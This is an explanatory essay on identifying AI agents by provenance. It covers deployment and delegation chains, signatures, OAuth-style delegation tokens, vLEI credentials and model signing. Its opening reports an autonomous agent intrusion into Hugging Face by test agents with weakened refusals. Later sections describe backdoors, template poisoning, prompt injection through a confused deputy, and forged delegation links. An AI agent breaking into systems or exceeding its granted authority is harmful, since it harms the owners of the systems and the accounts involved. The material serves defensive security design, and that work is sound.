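# Identifying autonomous AI agents by provenance: deployment chains, model signatures and who vouches for them

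## Why an AI agent is hard to identify

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, with little or no human direction at each step. Agents increasingly deal with strangers, such as shops, banks and other companies' agents. A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to deal with an agent, and they usually want to know who sent it and whom to call if it misbehaves. A human stranger could settle much of this by showing a passport, but an agent has none. The nearest substitute is its provenance, the record of where it came from. This includes the model it runs, its builder and host, and above all its deployer, the organisation or person that put it into service and can switch it off.

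### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. From a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, probably with software made for security research, but not which model the agents ran. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable model with no safeguards. The company also did not know whose agents they were. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, guessed that they belonged to one of the leading AI laboratories because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026).

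The deployer, OpenAI, did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its staff were investigating alerts on their own network when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had been running a combination of its models in an internal test. OpenAI gave a more exact account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which reported that a research model for internal use only had carried out most of the intrusion.

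The agents presented nothing to Hugging Face that identified them. Two companies identified them by comparing private records, which worked because both had kept them and the deployer was willing to come forward. If the deployer had been someone running a downloaded model on rented machines, with reasons to stay quiet, Hugging Face might have had only its guess to go on.

### What a passport rests on

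A passport works because a person's body stays recognisably the same, a state has kept a record of that person since birth, and the law treats the person as someone who can hold rights and owe duties. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) compares humans and agents on four similar criteria (substrate, persistence, verifiability and legal standing) and finds a structural difference on each.

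An AI agent has no single body to identify it by. Its model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in files that anyone with access can copy exactly. The hardware doesn't identify the agent either, because even one conversation with a language model can move between many chips in several data centres, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026). An operator may copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the entire conversation so far. In that last case, two agents share the same past, and neither has a better claim to be the original.

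Agents also change faster than people do. A deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions, swap its model and clear its memory in an afternoon while keeping its name. Arbel and colleagues compare this with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of a ship whose crew replaces every plank. Nobody has a general answer to when the ship, or the agent, becomes a new one. A person's fingerprints stay the same from year to year, but an agent can respond differently to the same input twice in a row, because language models pick their words partly at random. Researchers try to trace agents by their behaviour, but that behaviour changes whenever the configuration does.

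Anyone with a computer can start an AI agent without registering it with the state, and no court can fine an agent because it is not a legal person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with cars, which are not legal persons either but have number plates that can be traced through a registry to someone who is. On this view, identifying an agent means tracing its actions to a human or a company. The name need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legal claim.

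Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, and they think it will prove insufficient. Agents already make decisions that no human reviews, so the law will sometimes need to penalise the agent itself, and a penalty deters only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is punished whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. Directing penalties properly would require "thick" identity, a way of sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. This would work only if agents respond to penalties and such units exist. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the units are hard to find, partly because agents can operate as swarms of copies or in teams that mix models from different companies. They propose that the law define the units instead, through a new kind of corporation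 that humans own and AIs run.

Provenance mostly answers the thin question. Two instances (running copies of an agent, each with its own user and history) can have the same provenance and still pursue different goals. But the thin question tends to come first, as it did for Hugging Face, which needed to know whom to call.

### Four meanings of "the agent's identity"

AI agents are hard to identify partly because people use "identifying an agent" to mean different things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four meanings and warn that confusing them produces solutions to the wrong problem.

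| Level | What it consists of | Usual evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and their architecture | A fingerprint of the weights file; a model card, which describes the model | How someone has configured it |
| Configured agent | Standing instructions, persona, tools and access | A fingerprint of the instructions; a published description of the agent | Whether an outsider has since manipulated it |
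| Running process | One execution on one machine | A short-lived certificate from the hosting system | What the process will do next |
| Delegated authority | Permission from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | An access token that leads back to the principal | Which model or software is using the permission |

The Hugging Face case shows that identifying an agent at one level may reveal little about the others. One of the models OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also available to customers. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to refuse hacking tasks, so a customer's agent and a test agent could share a model and still be very different agents. The processes ran in a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), so a name for any one of them would have been little use a day later. The stolen logins carried real permissions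 that belonged to other people.

The four levels are also at different stages of development. Identifying running processes is the most mature. Companies already use SPIFFE, a standard under which a hosting system checks a process and then issues it a short-lived certificate. SPIFFE can distinguish the thousands of processes that one agent configuration may run as at once, but it certifies the container, not what the software inside will do. For delegated authority, the widely used OAuth standard works well for a single grant from a user to an application. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a longer chain, in which an agent passes part of its authority to a sub-agent and each step should narrow the permissions. A model card describes a model but doesn't prove that the model now running is the one described.

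Ordinary practice lags behind this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that a service accepts as proof of a right to use it. If ten agents share a key, the service's log shows them as a single caller.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Nearly every proposal for identifying agents uses the same few cryptographic tools, and they are the ones that already protect websites.

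A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. With the common SHA-256 function, the hash is 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has a model's published hash can therefore check that a weights file is exactly the published one. But every copy of the file has the same hash, so a hash can identify a model, not a particular instance of it. It also doesn't show who made the file.

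A digital signature is used to show who made something. The signer generates two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key to share. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes its hash H(*m*) and combines the hash with the private key to get a signature *s*. Anyone who has *m*, *s* and the public key can run a check that succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check doesn't show who the holder is, because anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim that they belong to a well-known company.

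A certificate fills that gap with a signed statement, from a third party, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. On the web the third parties are certificate authorities, organisations that check who controls a website before they issue its certificate. A browser does not come with every authority's public key, so it follows a chain of signatures. One authority signs the website's certificate, another signs that authority's certificate, and so on up to a "root" authority whose public key came with the browser or operating system. If every signature in the chain is valid, the browser accepts that the key belongs to the website, but a fraudulent shop can also hold a valid certificate for its own address.

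All this depends on mathematics that attackers cannot break, and that assumption is under some strain. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards institute, do not share the weaknesses. But newer schemes can also be vulnerable. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no system in use. Designers of agent credentials would do well to make the signature algorithm replaceable.

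### What an ID for an agent would need

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues describe a framework that many later proposals resemble. It is a design on paper, and they recommend only limited experiments with it. Their ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to one instance of an AI system, and attributes, which are any information relevant to that instance. Attributes might include the deployer's name, test results, past incidents or links to other instances. An aircraft's tail number similarly refers to one aeroplane and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

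An instance here is roughly one user's chat session. It is not the same as a running process, because one piece of hardware can handle several sessions at once. If a user regenerates a reply and continues from both versions, the session splits in two. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID with a link to its ancestor. These links matter most when agents create other agents. If an agent starts a dozen sub-agents to make scam calls, an investigator with one sub-agent's ID could follow the link to the original agent and its user. But a user could break the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

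Existing identifiers are not enough to identify an AI agent. A user account distinguishes one user from another but does not distinguish between agents run by the same user, and an API key generally works at only one service. An agent can also include a name in its requests, but an impostor can copy it.

Chan and colleagues then ask what must hold before a relying party can depend on an ID. They give four necessary conditions, where the "author" is whoever created the ID:

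1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one the author created.
2. The claimed author is the real author.
3. The ID corresponds to the instance in question.
4. The relying party trusts the author.

Each of the first three has a corresponding attack. In tampering, someone alters the ID on its way to the relying party. In ID spoofing, someone makes up an ID and attributes it to a respectable author. In instance spoofing, someone takes a genuine ID and attaches it to their own agent. Chan and colleagues call a system verifiable if it defends against all three.

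Suppose a company called Larch Travel deploys an agent that books hotel rooms. Larch writes and signs an ID containing the identifier "larch-booker:48213", a public key for that instance, and an attribute stating that a human reviews every booking above €500. When the agent contacts a hotel, the hotel's software checks the signature. If someone has changed €500 to €5,000 in transit, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The software also follows the chain of certificates from Larch's key to a root it already accepts, which rules out a forger who is only using Larch's name.

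A signed ID is still a file that an impostor can copy. So the hotel sends a fresh random number, and Larch's server must sign the booking request together with that number, using the private key that matches the one in the ID. An impostor who has only the file cannot do this. Chan and colleagues suggest a related method, tying the ID cryptographically to each output, as C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of media, ties a record to a photograph. Either method fails if the private key leaks. If the key is stored in software that someone can copy, every copy will pass the check, so Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to hardware.

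Even if the key is safe and every check succeeds, the hotel knows only that Larch made the statement about human review and that it applies to this instance. The hotel doesn't know whether anyone at Larch reviews the bookings. Larch may be lying, or it may have dismissed the reviewer last month and forgotten to update the ID. Chan and colleagues give a real example of such neglect. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, which describes the system and its risks. They treat accuracy as a further problem, since even a trusted author makes mistakes, and leave trust in the author outside the paper's scope because it raises social questions.

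If an outside certifier vouches for an agent, relying parties still have to decide whether to trust the certifier. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, a company that claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often certified them without any checks. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because the sites with the most to hide had the most to gain from a seal. Even a valid signature on every seal would not have solved this problem. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work. A relying party would also need to know what any deployer, auditor or registry that vouches for an agent was able to check, and what it would lose by being wrong.

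## The chain of companies and people behind an agent

Larch Travel, the imaginary company whose agent books hotel rooms, was the only company vouching for that agent. Real agents often have several companies behind them. One trained the model, another may have altered it, a third runs it on its own machines, and a company like Larch may have bought the finished agent from a fourth. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that deployers can form chains, in which one company runs a system for another, which modifies it and serves it to users, but they left these chains for later work. Researchers and companies have since proposed many ways to record them, mostly as drafts or prototypes.

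Two chains lead to an agent, and they are easily confused. The deployment chain is the sequence of parties that supplied, modified, hosted and deployed the agent. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants that pass a principal's authority to the agent and any sub-agents. If a faulty agent books the same room 400 times, the hotel needs the deployment chain to find someone who can fix the agent or switch it off. The hotel would use the delegation chain to check whether a customer who denies asking for a room had authorized the booking.

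Either chain can fail on its own. A properly built agent can act on stolen permission, and a customer can give real permission to an agent that someone has tampered with. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the stolen logins led back to people who had authorised nothing.

### From lab L to customer F

Suppose lab L trains a language model and releases its weights. Company B fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on conversations about travel. Company C hosts B's version on its servers and sells access to it. Company D writes a travel-booking agent that sends requests to the model at C. E, an online travel company, deploys D's agent under its own name. F, a customer, asks the agent to find and book a hotel room. The hotel is the relying party.

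L, B, C, D and E make up the deployment chain. The delegation chain runs from F to the agent and any sub-agents. E's agent may serve thousands of customers, so thousands of delegation chains can connect to a single deployment chain. If E used the agent to book rooms for its own staff, E would be both the principal and the deployer.

| Party | What it knows | What it can sign | What it can change unseen by the others | What the hotel loses if the link is missing |
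|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, the lab | How it trained and tested the original model | The hash of the released weights | The file on its download page, unless users compare hashes | Which model the others built on |
| B, the fine-tuner | Its training data and the model it started from | The hash of the new weights, with a link to L's | The model's behaviour, including its safety training | Any way to tell whether L's test results still apply |
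| C, the host | Which file it loads, and the requests and replies | A statement about the model and software it runs | Which model answers, and the text of requests and replies | Evidence that B's model is the one running |
| D, the builder | The agent's code, standing instructions and tools | A build record for each version | The code or instructions in the next update | Who can fix a fault in every copy of the agent |
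| E, the deployer | The agent's settings, logs and customer accounts | The agent's ID and the messages it sends | Settings, tools and access, at any moment | Who can switch the agent off |
| F, the customer | What F actually wants | Permission to act for F | Private instructions to the agent after signing | Evidence that anyone agreed to pay |

For a routine booking, the hotel probably cares most about E and F. L and B matter more after an incident, when an investigator wants to know whether other agents built on the same model have the same fault. EU law uses broader categories. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers.

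Fine-tuning changes the weights file and therefore its hash, so L's signature cannot cover B's version of the model and B has to sign a new hash. The prototype in *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) hashes a model at the end of fine-tuning, signs the hash, and refuses to load any file that fails the check. C could use such a signature to confirm that it had received B's file intact, but still wouldn't know what B had trained the model on. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that records of training and fine-tuning are often incomplete or impossible to verify, and warns of models with backdoors. B's signature would still be valid if B had planted a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

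Cheating is easiest for C. D sends a request and sees only the text that comes back, so C could answer with a cheaper model. Detecting the substitution requires tests rather than signatures.

### Recording who built and who runs the agent

The tools for recording a deployment chain come from ordinary software, which also passes through many people and companies before anyone runs it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a piece of software was built, including its source code and build process. Its levels grade how much of that history an outsider can verify.

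Sigstore is a set of tools for signing such records without a long-lived private key, which a thief could steal and use for years. Suppose D's automated build system finishes a new version of the booking agent. It uses an existing login token to prove its identity to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a new key to that build process. The build system signs the new version, records the signature in Rekor, a log that allows additions but no deletions, and deletes the key. Anyone can later check which build process signed the agent, from which source code, and when. But the build system will also sign malicious code if an attacker has added it to D's source.

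At the other end of the chain, the SPIFFE standard identifies running processes by giving each one a name such as "spiffe://e-travel.example/booking-agent". Before issuing a certificate for that name, software called SPIRE checks properties of the process, such as its user account and the hash of its container image, the package of software it runs from. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get the booking agent's certificate just by asking for it. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE together with OAuth in production. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies, proposes building on SPIFFE and other existing standards instead of inventing new ones for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the IETF,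 which develops internet standards, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it.

SPIFFE certificates identify the two programs at either end of a connection, so when an agent's request passes through a gateway, the next service receives the gateway's name instead of the agent's. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposed remedy in which the agent signs each request, including its time and destination. The signature travels with the request, and a thief who copies it cannot use it for a different request.

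Build records and runtime certificates are separate systems, and an attacker can exploit the gap between them. An agent identifies itself to other agents with an agent card, a file that describes what it does and how to reach it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) points out that someone could replace the card in storage with one that redirects traffic or contains malicious tool descriptions. SPIFFE would not detect the swap, because the right process is still serving the card.

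Red Hat's solution puts both kinds of evidence on one card. The build system signs the card with Sigstore and attaches the SLSA record. Rossoctl, open-source software that manages agents on computer clusters, then checks that the signature is valid, that it came from the expected source repository and build process, and that Rekor has an entry for it. Separately, Rossoctl uses SPIFFE to confirm that the card belongs to the process serving it. In the travel example, this would connect the agent that D built to the process that E runs.

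Administrators can start in an audit mode, which logs failures without blocking anything. With audit mode off, Rossoctl blocks cards whose Sigstore signature fails, but it still accepts cards with no Sigstore signature so that older agents keep working. An attacker who can replace a card may therefore be able to get past the check by leaving the signature off. An experimental SPIRE feature goes further and refuses a certificate to any process running from an unsigned container image. Red Hat describes all this as work in development, not a supported product, and acknowledges that neither check shows whether the agent has the skills listed on its card.

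A more ambitious design would put several links into a single credential. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose an "Agent Identity Card" that covers the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. In the travel example those would be D, the hash of D's code, a person at E who logged in to register the agent, and E's own systems. A central registry checks each of them and then signs:

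AIC = Sign_registry(agent's identifier ‖ public key ‖ maximum permissions)

The symbol ‖ means that the registry joins the items before signing them. The identifier is derived from the developer, the code and the setting. Zou and colleagues claim that each part has its own independently verifiable signature, but the formula contains only the registry's. A hotel that saw only this card would have to trust that the registry had checked everything else. The card also has no place for L, B or C. If the agent calls a model on someone else's servers, the hash of D's code stays the same whichever model those servers run. Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and leave performance tests for later.

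*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) does include the model. Just before an agent runs, the system compares its model, its tools and the hash of its standing instructions with the approved versions, and blocks the agent from starting if anything differs. So far the system has run only in a simulation, where the checker and the program it checks are parts of the same process. E could use a similar check to catch unapproved changes to its own agent. The check would not convince a hotel that distrusts E, and the system does not repeat it on agents that the request later reaches at other organisations.

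### Recording who authorised the agent

The delegation chain builds on OAuth, which lets someone give an app permission to use their account elsewhere, such as a calendar app that reads their airline bookings. The app receives an access token, a string it presents to the airline. The token's scope lists the actions the app may take. An agent that acts for someone and hires other agents needs more than this single grant.

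South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked tokens. F first logs in to an OpenID Provider, a service such as Google that confirms people's identities to other websites, and registers the agent there. The tokens are then:

- a user ID token, which the provider signs and which identifies F, as in an ordinary login
- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and may include its abilities and limitations
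- a delegation token, which F signs and which contains references to the other two tokens, the permissions, and an expiry date

If the references are hashes, nobody can move F's permission to a different agent without invalidating F's signature. The hotel can check all three tokens with the provider.

South and colleagues also consider how F should express the permissions. Most people would rather write "book me something reasonable near the station" than fill in a policy file, but that sentence is too vague for software to enforce. They suggest that a language model translate the request into structured rules, which F then reviews. They prefer rules about resources, such as which accounts or websites the agent may use, to rules about tasks, because ordinary software can enforce resource rules even if someone has tricked the agent. The approach has drawbacks. People who see too many approval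 requests start approving them without reading. An attacker might manipulate the model that translates the request. The OpenID Provider can also see which services the agent visits, which reveals a lot about F.

Longer chains need a record of every step. OAuth already has an optional "act" field that can list the agents involved, one nested inside another. But the standard requires services to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as background information. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the field also omits the limits that applied at each step, and that the authorisation server (the service that issues the tokens) writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated. Their Internet-Draft proposes a new field to fix both problems.

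Another draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), puts the agent and the principal in separate fields, so that every service in a series of calls can see both. But when an agent works independently, the principal's field contains the agent itself. A hotel that received such a token would have to find the responsible company some other way.

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, gives the most detailed account of what a relying party should check. OIDC-A is a proposal, despite the finished sound of its name. It adds a field called "delegation_chain", which lists the steps in order from the original user to the current agent. Each step must name who issued or validated it, who granted the permission, who received it, when this happened and the scope. It may also include a purpose, further constraints and an identifier that helps with revocation.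 A relying party must then:

1. check that the steps are in chronological order
2. confirm that it trusts the issuer of each step
3. check that whoever received permission in one step is the one granting it in the next
4. check that each step's scope is a subset of what the grantor holds
5. enforce any constraints
6. check the signatures, if the steps have individual signatures
7. apply its own policies, such as a maximum length for the chain

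### A sub-agent tries to pay

Suppose F authorises E's booking agent to search for rooms and to pay up to $500. The booking agent hands the searching to a sub-agent. In OIDC-A's format, the chain might look like this:

| Field | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | E's authorisation server | E's authorisation server |
| Grantor | F | Booking agent |
| Receiver | Booking agent | Search agent |
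| Time | 10:00:00 | 10:00:30 |
| Scope | search, pay | search |
| Constraints | Maximum payment $500 | None |

The search agent finds a room for $320 and tries to pay for it. The hotel's software checks the chain and finds it valid, because the times are in order, the booking agent appears as receiver and then as grantor, and {search} is a subset of {search, pay}. The hotel should still refuse the payment, even though $320 is less than $500, because the search agent's own scope contains only "search".

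If the search agent passed "pay" on to a third agent, rule 4 would catch it, because {pay} is not a subset of {search}. But if someone rewrote the second step's scope as "search, pay", the step would still pass rule 4, because the booking agent holds both permissions. The authorisation server's signature on the whole token should expose that change. However, OIDC-A does not require signatures on the individual steps, so a faulty or compromised server could record a grant that the booking agent never made, and the hotel could not tell.

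*AgentCap* (2026) closes this gap by having each delegator sign its own step. The verifier starts at the last agent and works back to the original grant, checking every signature, every reduction in scope and whether anyone has revoked a step. It never relies on an earlier result, since a chain that was valid a minute ago may not be valid now. *AIP* (2026) points out that ordinary OAuth is less flexible because only the authorisation server can narrow a token. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let the holder narrow a token, but every service that checks one must know the secret used to create it and could therefore forge one.

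The search agent could also ask the booking agent to pay. The booking agent has permission, so if it agrees, every check succeeds. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. It is a serious problem for language models because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, which the search agent then reads and passes to the booking agent.

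The $500 limit is also weaker than it looks. In OIDC-A it belongs in the optional constraints, and a limit on each payment does not stop an agent from paying $400 twice. Suppose the booking agent lets two sub-agents pay up to $500 each. Neither has more authority than the booking agent, but together they can spend $1,000, and *k* sub-agents could spend $500 × *k*. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that AIP has the same problem, because its spending limit applies to each token and is not a running balance. To enforce a $500 total, someone has to keep the balance in one place or divide the $500 among the sub-agents in advance.

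Comparing scopes is also harder than it was with "search" and "pay". In Nagabhushanaradhya's own example, a user grants "email calendar" and an agent passes on "calendar:view". The specification calls the second a strict subset of the first, but a computer comparing the words would not find "calendar:view" in the original list, so it needs a rule that access to a calendar includes viewing it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that nobody can check whether a permission has narrowed without an agreed ordering of permissions, and that such orderings still differ between fields. For example, a hotel and an airline may not agree on whether "change booking" includes "cancel booking".

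### When another company runs the sub-agent

So far E has run both agents. Suppose instead that the search agent belongs to another company, G. E's records no longer cover everything that happens, and the hotel may have to decide whether E hired G's agent.

G can record the link by including the hash of E's record in its own record and signing the result. Any later change to E's record would alter the hash and break the link, but creating the link doesn't require E's consent. Liu and Yu (2026) show in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that a thief who steals G's private key can therefore hash any of E's records they have seen and sign a new record claiming that E hired the thief's agent.

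Their remedy is to have both companies sign every link between them. In simplified form, they sign the same statement:

τ = (label, H(E's record), G's record)

The label prevents anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose. The verifier accepts the link only if E's and G's signatures on τ are both valid. A thief with G's key can produce only G's signature. Liu and Yu prove that the thief would then have to break the signature scheme or the hash function to forge the link, whereas the thief would always succeed if the verifier required only G's signature.

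They also built a prototype, which rejected all 27,000 chains they had corrupted, for example by removing an agent from the middle. They acknowledge that this mostly shows that the software follows its own rules. In another test, one agent found a second through its agent card, the second called a tool, and a language model wrote the reply. Over 30 tasks, the double signatures added 42 milliseconds on average, about 5.5% of the total time. When Liu and Yu simulated a stolen key, the single-signature version accepted the false link and the double-signature version rejected it. All the programs in that test ran on one computer, standing in for separate companies. In a further test on three cloud servers, verifying each of 1,000 chains took about 5 milliseconds.

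The method seems to add little overhead, but E's signing service must be online whenever its agent hires another company's agent, or the delegation fails. Thieves who have both companies' keys can invent any link they like, and so can the two companies if they collude. A company can also rewrite the part of the chain that lies entirely within its own systems. The method also needs a controlled list of deployers' keys, because if anyone could add themselves to it, a criminal's signature would look as valid as E's.

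### Connecting a chain to a registered organisation

The hotel still has to identify "E", the party at the top of the chain. A website certificate can connect E's key to a web address, but it doesn't have to name a company the hotel could sue.

Finance identifies companies and other legal entities by the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code unique to each entity. The non-profit Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system, and more than 3.4 million entities have a code. The codes are public, so anyone could copy E's LEI into a fraudulent agent's credential. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a signed version that only the real holder can use. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), contrasts the vLEI with a hardware key, which can show that an agent runs on a particular device but not that it represents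 "a licensed importer in Rotterdam".

The vLEI relies on a chain of signatures that leads back to GLEIF. GLEIF accredits issuers, an issuer signs a credential for E, and a further credential shows that a named person holds a certain role at E, such as chief information officer. *AGTP-LEI*, an Internet-Draft (Hood, 2026), extends this to agents by having that officer sign an authorisation for a specific agent. The hotel's software would look up E's LEI in the public register, follow the signatures back to GLEIF, and confirm that the issuer is still accredited. It would also check that none of the credentials has been revoked. Hood insists on repeating this check each time, because an officer may have left the company recently, or someone could be using an issuer's stolen key to sign false credentials.

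GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes something similar, called an Agent Mandate Credential. In its main example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount and for a limited period. When the agent orders a payment, it sends the whole chain, from the company through the officer to the mandate, so it doesn't need the company's bank login. The payment company pays only after verifying the chain and confirming that the mandate is still in force and covers the transaction.

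GLEIF would keep the credential separate from the software that decides whether a payment should go ahead. The credential sets the outer limits, and the software could check details that change with each payment, such as whether the recipient is under sanctions. The software would also be a natural place to track spending against the $500. GLEIF lists five candidates to operate it, including the customer's bank, the payment network and the customer's own company, and notes that each has commercial reasons to want the role.

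Organisations can already obtain vLEIs, and GLEIF has tested them with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, as a way for businesses to prove their identity across borders, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*. The Agent Mandate Credential is only a proposal, with no formal data format yet and no standard way for payment companies to receive it. GLEIF has not settled whether an agent's mandate should allow further delegation to sub-agents or whether each sub-agent should need its own. GLEIF's first pilot concept excludes chains of several agents.

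GLEIF also considers extending the system to hosts. A cloud company like C could use its own vLEI to sign statements about the software running on its machines, which would link those statements to a registered name. Cloud companies would have to join GLEIF's scheme as issuers, and the terms are unresolved.

In the travel example, a vLEI would connect the agent to E, a registered company, and to the officer at E who approved it. It would be less useful for identifying F, because a private person usually has no LEI. The hotel would still need something like South and colleagues' tokens to know that F wanted a room. Registration also doesn't make a company honest, though it does make the company easier to find. GLEIF argues that agreeing on a precise and lasting identity for agents could take a long time, and that meanwhile it may be more practical to establish who controls an agent and what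 it is allowed to do.

### Authority and intent

A complete chain shows that F gave the agent the power to make a certain kind of payment, but not that F wanted a particular purchase. Suppose F wants a room near a hospital in Birmingham, England, and authorises the agent to search and to pay up to $500. The agent pays $460 for a non-refundable room in Birmingham, Alabama. F signed the grant, E deployed the agent, and the payment is within both the scope and the limit, so the hotel could check every signature and would have no reason to refuse.

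Some of the gap comes from how people write permissions. "Pay up to $500" leaves out most of what F cares about. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how details also disappear along the chain. An agent summarises the task for a sub-agent, which may receive only part of the description. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The word "England" could easily be lost at one of these steps. The newer proposals broadly agree that a chain should preserve its history and narrow permissions at every step, but the same paper cautions that only a few early sources share this intuition and it is not yet a consensus.

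Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read documents and send email. Nothing in its token stops it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may be able to cause such a leak without forging anything.

Some designers have tried to include the user's intent in the delegation chain. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each delegation token includes a description of what the grantor wants, as text and as a list of numbers representing its meaning, along with the permitted actions and the hash of the previous token. That would at least carry "Birmingham, England" to the last sub-agent. South and colleagues suggest that a sub-agent first send back its own interpretation of the limits for the user or the first agent to approve. If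 the search agent replied "hotels in Birmingham, Alabama", either could correct it before it spent any money. Both ideas help with misunderstandings, but they help less with an agent that an attacker has taken over, since it could return the right interpretation and then do something else.

GLEIF lists a related problem as unsolved. A mandate applies to an agent in a particular configuration, and the relying party would need to know that the agent is still in that configuration when it acts. E might have changed the agent's instructions an hour after F signed.

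If something goes wrong, the hotel could use the same record to show that F had authorised payments up to $500, and F could use it to show which company had deployed the agent. Under the law of agency, someone can be bound by what their representative does if a reasonable outsider would think the representative had permission. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, but the judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website.

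## What a model provider can sign

In the travel example, L, the lab that trained the original model, has so far signed only the hash of its weights. L could also sign a record for a compressed copy of the model, another record that ties a host's key to the model, and each reply the model generates. Some companies already sign weights, but signed replies exist mostly in drafts. Several AI companies have started to sign their agents' web requests. These signatures help a website work out who sent an agent, but not which model the agent runs.

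### Signing the weights

A released model usually consists of many files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for signing all these files together. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

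The provider hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, using either Sigstore or a conventional long-lived key. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that every file is the one the signer released, even if they downloaded it from an untrustworthy website.

The signature can't show what happened before signing. An insider at L could alter the weights after training, and L would then sign the altered version. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and again at publication. L could add other claims to the manifest, such as a test score, but the signature would show only that L had made them.

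Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that wrap the user's text before it reaches the model. People often edit templates after signing, and a check on the weights alone misses the change. Signing the whole bundle and checking it each time the model runs would stop this attack, but few publishers on open model sites do so.

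Weight signing works at scale in at least one large catalogue, but it is not yet the norm. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's data-science site, that automatically signs models on upload. But in a conference talk in October, Sun and Evans (2026), of the computer maker Dell, still listed unsigned models among the main gaps in AI provenance.

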